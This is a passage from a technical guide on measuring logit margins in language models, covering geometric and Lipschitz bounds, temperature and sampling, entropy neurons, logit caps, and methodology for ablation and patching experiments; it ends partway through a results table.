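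Doubling x also doubles σ(x), so the logits stay the same. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the model's choice depends only on the direction of x. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere, which the learned weights and the unembedding then turn into an ellipse in the space of logits. Moving h straight to the nearest boundary usually takes it off the surface on which normalised vectors lie, to a point that no residual stream could produce. The distance d_j is still a valid lower limit because it holds for every move of h, including those that stay on the surface.

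For models without biases, we can also calculate the exact distance in the residual stream. Dividing by σ(x) never changes the sign of a gap, so c and j tie exactly where (w̃_c − w̃_j) · x = 0. This is again a hyperplane, and its distance from x is

$$\frac{\sigma(x)\,(z_c - z_j)}{\|\tilde w_c - \tilde w_j\|} .$$

With the same logits, a residual stream that is twice as long therefore has to move twice as far. Absorbing g also changes the norms in the denominator, so the nearest competitor may differ from the one found using h. A claim about which token is nearest should specify which vector the distance refers to.

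Token biases or LayerNorm's learned offset generally make the boundary curved. Researchers can then use a first-order approximation, treating the gap as if it kept changing at its initial rate. Zhang and colleagues show that, to first order, only the perpendicular part of a change to x affects its direction, and that the effect is inversely proportional to ‖x‖.

This approximation can overestimate the distance. If there are no biases and θ is the angle between x and the boundary, the true distance is ‖x‖ sin θ and the first-order estimate is ‖x‖ tan θ. When ‖x‖ is 100 and θ is 30°, these are 50.0 and 57.7, so a change of length 55 could cause a flip even though it is shorter than the estimate. The two values are nearly equal when θ is small.

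### Extending the bound to earlier layers

Measuring distances at an earlier layer by multiplying its residual stream by the final unembedding matrix ignores everything the later layers compute. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports that margins calculated this way were close to zero in layers 4 to 20 of the model it examines, and that the associated margin penalty did not correlate with the model's final prediction error. It warns against treating these margins as the decisions of an intermediate classifier.

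A valid bound requires a limit on how much the later layers can amplify a change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. For the linear readout, the logit gap between c and j is L-Lipschitz with L = ‖w_c − w_j‖. The layers between an earlier residual stream and the logits are not linear, so their sensitivity varies with the input, and a researcher may only have a value of L that holds near the clean run.

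*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* states the resulting guarantee, a standard one in the study of classifiers. Suppose that every gap z_c − z_j is L-Lipschitz for all inputs within a distance R of the clean input. Then any change δ with

$$\|\delta\| < \min\{R,\; m/L\}$$

preserves the choice of c. Each gap starts at m or more and can shrink by at most L‖δ‖, so it stays above zero.

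The limit R is essential, as a one-dimensional example from the same paper shows. Let the gap be q(x) = 1 + x − 100x², with the clean input at x = 0. Between −0.01 and 0.01 the slope never exceeds 3, so L = 3 is valid there, and m/L is about 0.33. But q(0.2) = −2.8, so a change of 0.2 flips the choice even though it is smaller than m/L. This can happen because L = 3 is valid only within 0.01 of the clean input.

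Applying the bound requires the clean margin, a limit on the size of the change, and a value of L that holds everywhere the change could reach. The size must include changes at every text position the intervention affects, because attention carries information between positions. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers kept some of a decoder's input vectors fixed and altered only the vectors around them, yet between 1.1% and 2.4% of the tokens decoded at the fixed positions changed.

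The constant L is the hardest to obtain, because a single gradient gives the sensitivity at only one point and the sensitivity may be greater nearby. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* tests a first-order distance, which divides each gap by the norm of its gradient and considers only the two strongest competitors. Of 198 perturbations along the gradient that were shorter than this distance, 27 still caused a flip. The distance does help estimate relative risk, though. When both scores were adjusted for perturbation size, it ranked flips along the gradient slightly better than the margin did in all nine testable conditions, although four of the differences were compatible with zero.

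Multiplying the limits for separate layers avoids relying on single gradients, but usually gives a very large L. Under the rules listed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), constants multiply when one function feeds into another and add when their outputs are summed. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer whose own constant is 1 has a total constant of up to 1 + 1 = 2. Thirty such layers give 2³⁰, or about a billion. Even if the readout added no amplification, a margin of 2.5 would then rule out a flip only for changes shorter than about two billionths. A change would grow by the full product only if every layer amplified it as much as possible, but the direction one layer amplifies most is rarely the direction the next layer amplifies most.

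Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much this loosens the bound in an ordinary image classifier. They divide the margin by √2 L, where L applies to the whole vector of logits, or use a separate bound for each pair of classes. The constant calculated from the layers was about 39.9 times their estimate of the network's true global constant. Replacing the global constant with one for the area around each image would have improved the bound by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest label-changing perturbation they found was 1.82 times larger still. The guaranteed distance was therefore roughly one-eightieth the size of that perturbation. The individual factors are approximate because the researchers estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find.

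Transformers add a further difficulty because standard attention multiplies vectors derived from its inputs by one another, so it becomes more sensitive as those inputs grow. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that no single constant covers all possible inputs, and that the available local limits grow with the length of the text and the norm of the input. Normalising the inputs first controls their norm, but normalisation divides by σ(x), so it is itself very sensitive when σ(x) is small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a tighter local limit that depends on how attention is distributed over the positions, and tests it on an image transformer with 196 positions.

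Researchers have also tried to keep L small by constraining the weights during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and L below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Relaxing the constraint enough to match the baseline raised the calculated upper limit on L to 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual sensitivity may be far lower, but dividing any realistic margin by this limit gives a guarantee too small to be useful.

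An actual flip gives an upper bound on the distance, which can be no greater than the length of the change that caused the flip. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend their method to nonlinear networks by approximating the boundaries as flat, moving to the nearest one, and repeating until the label changes. The method doesn't guarantee finding the shortest such change, so a smaller one might still flip the output.

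## Accounting for scale and temperature

Models differ in the scale of their logits. Within one model, the temperature setting, certain neurons and a cap that some models put on their logits can also widen or narrow the gaps between logits without changing which token ranks first. Researchers who compare two margins need to know which of these factors differ between them.

### Shifts, scales and temperature

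Suppose we replace every logit z_v with a·z_v + b, where a is a positive number. The margin becomes

$$(a z_c + b) - \max_{j \neq c}\,(a z_j + b) = a\,m .$$

The constant b cancels, and the factor a multiplies the margin. The tokens stay in the same order, so greedy decoding makes the same choice.

Many companies that sell access to their models return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the margin can be computed from either. The log-probability of token v is z_v − log Σ_u e^{z_u}, and the term after the minus sign is the same for every token, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses this to compute margins from stored log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The gap equals the margin m when the log-probabilities come from the unscaled logits,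 which is how *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) defines them. If the software has already divided the logits by a temperature T, the gap is m/T, and multiplying it by T recovers m.

Dividing the logits by T is the case a = 1/T. The chosen token is then e^{m/T} times as probable as its strongest competitor. The following values are for the four logits of the Paris example (12.0, 9.5, 8.0 and 7.0) at three temperatures.

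| T | Margin after division, m/T | "Paris" to "London" probability ratio | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.903 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.665 | 0.191 |

A lower temperature makes "Paris" more probable, but it doesn't make the greedy choice harder to change, because dividing by the temperature scales the margin and an intervention's effect equally. If an intervention lets "London" gain 2.6 on "Paris" before the division, then at T = 0.5 the gain is 5.2 and the margin is 5.0. At T = 2 the gain is 1.3 and the margin is 1.25. "London" overtakes "Paris" in both cases.

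### Log-odds as a smooth margin

The margin compares the chosen token only with its strongest competitor, so it doesn't determine the top probability. With twenty equal competitors, for example, a margin of 2.5 at T = 1 gives the chosen token a probability of 0.379.

A quantity that does include the other tokens is the log-odds of the chosen token, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. The softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

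$$s = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j} .$$

This is the definition of the margin with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) uses the same standard identity in the other direction, to rewrite each softmax output as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) of one score minus the log-sum-exp of the rest.

With n other tokens, the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. Taking logarithms gives

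$$m - \log n \;\le\; s \;\le\; m .$$

In the Paris example, the margin m is 2.5 and the log-odds s are 2.23. With twenty equal competitors, s is 2.5 − log 20, or about −0.50. The log-odds are positive exactly when the chosen token has more than half of the probability, so a token with positive log-odds always ranks first, but one with negative log-odds can still rank first. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log n is about 11.5, so the two measures can differ greatly when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

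The disagreement disappears at low temperatures. Computing the log-odds at temperature T and multiplying by T, to return to the original units, gives

$$s_T = z_c - T\log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j/T}, \qquad m - T\log n \;\le\; s_T \;\le\; m .$$

As T approaches zero, both limits approach m. For "Paris", s_T is 1.37 at T = 2, 2.23 at T = 1, 2.47 at T = 0.5 and 2.4994 at T = 0.25.

The log-odds s have a derivative everywhere, unlike the recomputed margin. Raising a competitor's logit lowers s at a rate equal to that competitor's share of the probability not assigned to c. In the Paris example, the shares are 77% for "London", 17% for "Rome" and 6% for "the". A researcher who screens components with derivatives therefore doesn't have to choose a competitor first, and the derivatives will reflect a change that slightly raises several competitors' logits.

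The gain in accuracy can be small, though. Under the earlier intervention that put "the" in first place, the clean slope of the log-odds predicts a value of −0.07 at full strength, but the actual value is −0.91. That is an error of 0.84, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary margin. The error is large because "the" starts with only 6% of the weight and ends with most of it. Smoothing removes the kink, but the log-odds still follow a curve, so the slope at one end can predict the value at the other end poorly.

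### Sampling with fixed random draws

When a model samples its tokens, a change in the output may come from the intervention or from the random sampling. Fixing the random draws separates the two, and the margin then extends naturally to sampled tokens.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes how most current software samples tokens. If the user has asked to exclude unlikely tokens, the program first sets their logits to minus infinity. It then draws an independent random number g_v from the Gumbel distribution for each token v, and outputs the token with the largest value of z_v + T·g_v. (Each g_v can be computed as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.) This "Gumbel-max" procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. With only two tokens, for example, the difference between their draws follows a logistic distribution, so c is selected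 with probability 1/(1 + e^{−m/T}), which equals its softmax probability.

Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which is largest. Once the draws are fixed, sampling is therefore greedy decoding applied to z_v/T + g_v, and the margin that determines a flip is

$$M = \left(\frac{z_c}{T} + g_c\right) - \max_{j\neq c}\left(\frac{z_j}{T} + g_j\right).$$

Suppose the draws are −0.4 for "Paris", 2.6 for "London", 0.3 for "Rome" and 0.9 for "the". At T = 1 the scores are 11.6, 12.1, 8.3 and 7.9, so the program outputs "London" with a margin of 0.5. An intervention that raised "Paris" by 0.6 would change the output to "Paris". The ordinary margin of 2.5 for "Paris" does not show that the two tokens are this close. At T = 0.5, the same draws give "Paris" 23.6 and "London" 21.6, so the program outputs "Paris". The output switches at a temperature of about 0.83.

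Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. The company supplies its random seed, and a verifier with the same model recomputes the scores, then takes the largest score minus the score of the token the company reported. The result is zero if the tokens agree, which they did for over 98% of tokens when the company was honest. Small numerical differences between machines caused the other mismatches. If the verifier's filter has removed the reported token, the difference is infinite, so the researchers cap it.

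They work with z_v + T·g_v, which is T times the score in the formula for M, and they note that differences on this scale are easy to compare between temperatures. The units are comparable, since a disturbance of 0.1 to a logit moves the difference by 0.1 at any T, but the difference itself still depends on T. In the example, "Paris" trails "London" by 0.5 on this scale at T = 1 and leads by 1.0 at T = 0.5.

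Small changes in temperature can therefore be hard to detect. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 adds a tenth of the difference between two tokens' draws, or 0.3 for "London" against "Paris". The verifier could detect that change in Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the change was harder to distinguish from the normal variation between two types of GPU.

### Neurons that change the scale

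Models also appear to adjust the scale of their own logits. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model that had some of the largest weights in the network but almost no direct effect on the logits. When they set its activation higher, the scale σ in the final LayerNorm rose sharply. Dividing by a larger σ pulled the logits together and spread the probability over more tokens, but hardly changed the rank of the true next token. They compared the effect to raising the temperature, and named such units entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. A second neuron, with nearly opposite output weights, made the distribution sharper.

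The simplest case is a model with RMSNorm and no token biases. Suppose its final residual stream has length 100, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75 in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(100² + 75²) = 125, so the normalisation divides by a number 1.25 times as large. This multiplies every logit by 0.8, so the margin of "Paris" falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and its probability falls from 90.3% to 83.7%. No token changes rank, and the result is the same as setting T = 1.25.

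In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the directions that make this possible. They ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how much the unembedding matrix scales each one. The scaling factor drops nearly to zero for roughly the last dozen, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those.

To test whether the neurons act through the normalisation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the test while holding σ at its value from the unmodified run. For 100 randomly selected neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding σ fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, in some cases nearly all of it. They found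 similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

One of these neurons may limit the model's confidence. When GPT-2 Small read a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, it became much more confident on the second reading. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its first-reading average cut the entropy by up to a further 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong. Gurnee and colleagues were more cautious about purpose, because forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron that way. They also saw cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy.

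For anyone measuring margins, such neurons are a trap. Ablating one that normally dampens the logits will widen the margin of whatever token is in first place, and the neuron will look as if it had been arguing against that token in particular. The fix is the one Stolfo and colleagues used. Let m_fixed be the margin after an intervention, computed with σ held at its clean value. In a model with RMSNorm and no token biases, the actual margin is

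$$m' = m_{\text{fixed}} \cdot \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x')} ,$$

where x and x′ are the residual streams before and after. The second factor is always positive, so the change of scale can't cause a flip by itself, and m_fixed alone determines whether c keeps first place. Token biases and LayerNorm's learned offset do not shrink with the rest of the logit, so in models that have them a large change of σ can alter the ranking too.

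Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence without scaling all the logits uniformly. These neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text, so they change the margin between two tokens only if the tokens differ in frequency. One such neuron, in a Pythia model, lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. One would expect a less confident model to favor common tokens instead, and the researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

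Removing the normalisation gave further evidence that entropy neurons depend on it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ with a constant in every LayerNorm of several GPT-2 models, one at a time, and trained the models briefly after each replacement. Ablating any of the three main entropy neurons changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 (going by the paper's confidence interval) to 0.034.

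The idle neurons probably explain only part of the overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues consider the increase too large for the neurons alone to explain, and suggest that other components may work poorly when the size of their inputs varies. Their control model, which had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, also relied less on the three neurons than the original model did.

It isn't clear how much entropy neurons explain in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which often differ in confidence. The two versions shared most of their entropy neurons, with very similar properties, so these neurons do not seem to explain the difference in confidence. Finding them in newer models may also require a different method. Researchers first noticed entropy neurons in GPT-2 by their large weights, but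 *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the ones it selected in Llama-3-8B had smaller weights than other neurons.

### Capped logits

Some models pass their logits through a function that limits their size, mainly to keep training stable. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula

$$\tilde z_v = 30 \tanh\!\left(\frac{z_v}{30}\right)$$

for the final layer, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Because tanh always increases, the tokens stay in the same order and greedy decoding is unaffected. But the function is nearly straight around zero and almost flat far from it, so the same gap shrinks by different amounts depending on where it lies.

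In the Paris example, the cap would turn 12.0 and 9.5 into about 11.40 and 9.19, a margin of 2.20. If we first added 30 to every logit, the cap would turn the top two, now 42.0 and 39.5, into about 26.56 and 25.98, a margin of 0.58. "Paris" would be 9 times as probable as "London" in the first case and 1.8 times as probable in the second. Adding a constant to every logit therefore makes no difference only if it is done after the cap.

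*Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) applies capping to the scores inside attention and interprets it as an adaptive form of temperature control. The comparison is helpful, but this "temperature" varies from token to token. In the Paris example, the cap divides the gap by 1.13 when the logits are near 12 and by 4.3 when they are near 42, whereas a real temperature would divide it by the same number in both cases.

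The flat region matters in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies interventions along learned directions inside models, examined the raw logits of the two competing answers in Gemma-2 at the midpoint of an interpolation between two states. Their median absolute value was 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that value, a small change in a raw logit changes the capped logit by only about 22% as much. A geometric formula predicted the largest effect of an intervention with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% in models without a cap, but 28% in Gemma-2.

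The cap does not have to be symmetric around zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, uses 23σ((z + 5)/7.5), where σ here is the sigmoid function. The model's logits all lie between 0 and 23, so no margin can exceed 23, compared with 60 under Gemma-2's cap.

*Whose Effect Is It?* also recomputed Gemma-2's final logits without the cap, keeping the weights and internal vectors the same. This is sensible for any capped model, because the capped margin gives the probabilities, while the uncapped margin shows how much of a change came from the residual stream before the cap compressed it. Apart from rounding, the two margins have the same sign, so either one shows whether a flip occurred.

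### Dividing the margin by something

If scale differs between two cases, one can divide the margin by a measure of that scale. This is necessary when the claim is about how easily something could change the choice, or about the pattern of the logits apart from their overall size. Claims about probability don't require it, because at T = 1 a margin of 2.5 in the final logits means a probability ratio of 12.2 in every model and on every prompt.

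The table shows how four measures change when the Paris logits are modified. Doubling every logit changes the probabilities, adding 100 to every logit does not, and adding a fifth token with a logit of −10 barely changes them. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the logits.

| Measure for "Paris" | Original | All logits doubled | 100 added to all | Fifth token at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
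| Log-odds | 2.23 | 4.95 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Margin ÷ spread | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.32 |
| Second logit ÷ top logit | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the logits gives a measure that is unaffected by shifting or rescaling them. It is a reasonable way to compare prompts within one model, or to check whether an intervention did more than rescale the logits. It can also put readouts from different layers on a common scale, although an early layer's readout is still not a decision. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that the standard deviation covers the whole vocabulary, and most tokens have no chance of ranking first. Two models that have different vocabularies, or that score these unlikely tokens differently, could have the same top probabilities but very different values on this measure. Comparing models this way therefore provides only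 weak evidence.

Dividing the margin instead by the distance between the two tokens' unembedding vectors gives the distance to a tie derived in the previous section. This distance can be compared between prompts and between pairs of tokens, but only for the final vector of one model. Another model's vectors have a different length and dimension, so the same distance may be a much larger or smaller fraction of a vector's length. For an earlier layer, the denominator must be the margin's sensitivity to changes in that layer's vector, which is much harder to obtain.

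Dividing the margin by the noise scale gives the ratio most directly related to flips. The noise scale is the amount by which a disturbance typically changes the margin. A margin of 2.5 is 50 times the noise scale if the disturbance typically moves it by 0.05, but only 1.25 times if the disturbance typically moves it by 2. Temperature cancels from this ratio because it divides both the margin and the noise scale. Researchers can use the ratio to compare prompts, layers and models if they measure the same kind of disturbance separately in each case, since a ratio for rounding errors doesn't show how rewording the prompt would affect the token choice. To compare two layers, they would disturb each in turn and record the change in the final margin.

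### The ratio of the top two logits

*MARS* normalises by the top logit itself. The method speeds up text generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. Under the usual greedy rule, the large model rejects any draft token that isn't its own first choice. MARS also accepts its second choice when the ratio of the second logit to the top one exceeds 0.9. Writing z₁ and z₂ for these logits,

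$$r = \frac{z_2}{z_1} = 1 - \frac{m}{z_1},$$

so for a positive top logit the condition r > 0.9 means that the margin is less than a tenth of z₁.

The paper presents the ratio as independent of the overall magnitude of the logits. This holds when every logit is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels, but not when the same number is added to every logit. The ratio for "Paris" and "London" is 9.5/12 = 0.79, so MARS would reject a draft of "London". Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the ratio to 109.5/112 = 0.98, so MARS would accept the draft. Subtracting 13 instead gives −3.5/−1 = 3.5, which also exceeds the 0.9 threshold. To guard against negative logits, the paper checks that the top logits were consistently positive in the models it examined.

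A finished model's logits have a fixed baseline, but its output probabilities don't determine it. If we added the same vector u to every unembedding vector, each logit would rise by u · h. The new model would give the same probabilities as the original for every text, but MARS could give different results for the two models, by an amount that varied from position to position.

The other argument for the logit ratio is that the softmax exaggerates differences when logits are large, so a probability ratio overstates the model's preference. This seems mistaken as a claim about the model, because the probability ratio is the model's preference in sampling. If the top logit is 30, a threshold of 0.9 accepts any runner-up with a logit of at least 27, including one that is about 20 times less probable. The paper's plots for Qwen3-8B show that tokens with logit ratios above 0.9 cover the full range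 of probability ratios. The paper presents this as a strength, because the method accepts usable tokens that a probability-based rule would reject.

The ratio works fairly well as an engineering choice. On a benchmark of conversational questions, average quality scores stayed within 0.18 points of ordinary generation for all five models tested. On Chinese-to-English translation, MARS with Qwen3-8B had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, of 29.67, against 29.71 for ordinary generation. With Vicuna-13B, the same threshold lowered the score more, from 22.62 to 21.50. The paper links vocabulary size to the models' different responses to the threshold, but different logit baselines could also contribute.

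The ratio can therefore be used to rank positions within one model, though the baseline may vary between prompts. Comparisons between models or between layers aren't supported because their baselines are unrelated, and a threshold that works for one model needs to be retested on another.

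## Measuring margins in ablation and patching experiments

In an ablation or patching experiment, a researcher measures the margin with and without a change to some part of the model, and treats the difference as that part's effect. The difference is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether the effect is specific to that part and how much of it the rest of the model has offset.

### The procedure

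1. Run the model on each prompt without any change, and keep the prompts whose clean margin m is above a chosen minimum.
2. Run the model again with the intervention and save all the logits, not just those of two chosen tokens.
3. For each prompt, compute the relative margin drop, (m − m′)/m, where m′ is the margin after the intervention.
4. Count the flips.
5. Repeat the intervention on randomly chosen parts of the same kind, in the same number and the same layers.
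6. Repeat some of the runs under different computing conditions, to find out how far rounding alone moves the margin.

A relative margin drop of 0 means no change, 1 means a tie, and anything higher means a flip. Dividing by the clean margin m makes models with different logit scales comparable, but the ratio is unstable when m is small. If m is 0.1, a drop of 0.3 gives a relative drop of 3. Yavuz kept a two-step question only if its clean margin was at least 1 and the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly. Of 20 questions, 11 passed for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Results from a filtered set like this probably understate how often the same intervention would flip answers with smaller margins.

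Finally, Yavuz remeasured 30 interventions per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored intermediate results. The largest discrepancy ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. These runs used bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one large logit could account for the 0.125 discrepancy. A discrepancy of 0.5 is half the smallest clean margin that the filter allowed. On a question with that margin, relative drops of 0.9 and 1.1 might differ only by rounding, even though only the second counts as a flip. Every batch also included an unmodified run as a baseline. For a separate study of smaller effects, Yavuz switched to 32-bit numbers because bfloat16 was too coarse to measure single neurons.

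Patching can go in either direction. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying activations from an altered prompt into the clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. In the second case the starting point is the altered run, so the clean margin is the wrong denominator. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

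$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}} ,$$

where D is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer. This is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores the full difference.

### Why random controls are not enough

A random control shows whether any group with the same number of parts would have had the same effect. Its usefulness depends on how closely the random parts match the selected ones. Yavuz matched random neurons to the selected ones layer by layer but drew only one random group per question. Shreyas and colleagues drew many random columns of weights, matching them in number but not in layer or size, so some of the difference they found might come from where the selected columns are.

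Even a comparison with a well-matched random group can fail to expose a misleading result. In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected twelve neurons from the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that an MLP computes before writing its output to the residual stream. Setting all twelve to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These results could be misread as evidence that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals.

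Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. This should have damaged the answer if the neurons carried information about Paris, but the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons took nearly the same values on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that this signal carried information about any particular question.

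This second kind of control, which uses values from other inputs of the same type, is easy to add. It also explains why ablating with an average is usually safer than ablating with zeros. Replacing these twelve neurons' values with their averages over a separate set of questions also had almost no effect.

### Partial effects and changed answers

Researchers disagree about whether to report how far the margin moved or how often the answer changed. A count of changed answers can miss parts of the model that supply only some of the margin, as in the earlier example of three attention heads.

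Makelov and colleagues raised this objection using the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. They measured the fractional logit difference decrease, the relative drop in margin averaged over prompts, with the other name as a fixed competitor. They compared it with interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicted the other name. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by an average of 46.7%, but the model predicted the other name in only 4.2% of patches. They argue that a part is important if patching it consistently removes half of the difference, since patching three such parts together would reliably change the prediction.

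The same experiment shows how a large partial effect can mislead. Patching the whole MLP instead of the one direction raised the difference by 8%. Makelov and colleagues explain the contrast by splitting the direction into two components. The first differs between the two prompts but does not affect the rest of the model, while the second can affect the output but normally has about the same value on both prompts. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first component to change the second.

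They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third value. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the component along the diagonal between the first two hidden values with the one from x = 3. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network now behaves as if its input were 3, even though the patch didn't change the third value. In GPT-2 Small, removing the unreadable component from the patched direction reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The original patch did change the logits, but this was poor evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary text.

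An average relative drop above 100% doesn't imply that the patch makes the model prefer the other name more often than not, although Makelov and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose two prompts have clean differences of 4.0 and 0.5, and a patch lowers each by 1.0. The relative drops are 25% and 200%, which average 112.5%, but only the second answer flips. Dividing the total drop of 2.0 by the total clean difference of 4.5 gives 44%. Averaging the ratios gives the most weight to the prompts with the smallest clean margins, which may have contributed to the 111.5% average drop described earlier.

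Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with the probability of the correct answer, which is also a continuous measure. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower paired with one about the Colosseum, and restored the clean outputs of GPT-2 XL's MLPs in blocks of five layers. Earlier research had concluded that the model retrieves facts mainly at the last token of the subject's name. The table gives the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the middle tokens of the name.

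| How they altered the prompt | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject's vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a swapped subject, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the effect on the logit difference is larger at the middle tokens than at the last one. The same change in a logit can move a probability a little or a lot, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two measures.

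Measuring probability can also miss parts of the model that lower the score of the correct answer. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads known to do this in the Mary and John task. Restoring such a head in the altered run should make the correct name less probable, but in Zhang and Nanda's runs that probability was already only 0.03 on average, and it can't fall below zero. They counted an effect as detected if it was two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of 0.027. One of the heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. When they altered the prompt more drastically, by replacing all three occurrences of names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They detected both heads in both experiments when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

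These results are from 2023 and from small, old models, but later advice still mostly favors logit differences, while allowing counts of changed answers for some purposes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work, where the aim is to find parts of the model that contribute something to the answer. Accuracy can suit confirmatory work, where the researcher already has a hypothesis and wants to know whether the model still answers correctly. They also advise computing several measures each time, because running the model takes far more compute than calculating another measure from its output.

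Even with a good metric, researchers must still choose how to alter the prompt, which Zhang and Nanda also examined. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list as a weakness of the field that different altered prompts for the same task lead to different circuits. Their method ranks parts using only paraphrases of the original prompts, and it did about as well as established methods or better on twelve tasks in two small models. To score the rankings, however, they replace the activations of the top-ranked parts with those from altered prompts and measure how quickly the metric departs from its clean value. The choice of altered prompt therefore still affects how good a ranking appears.

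### How much of a group a flip requires

It is easy to show that an ablation changes a model's answer, but also easy to read too much into the result. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause a change like this, and whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

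In the experiments described earlier on three smaller models, Yavuz patched neurons with their values from the first step of a two-step question. In the Lion King question, the first step leads from the film to Simba, and the second leads from Simba to Scar, who killed Simba's father. For each question, Yavuz ranked the neurons by a gradient estimate of their effect and patched the top 300 one at a time. Yavuz then selected twelve neurons, the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate, and measured the effect of all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of these neurons, including the empty one.

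A flip here means that the intermediate answer's first token has gained a higher logit than the final answer's first token. The last two rows of the table exclude questions that the whole group didn't flip.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
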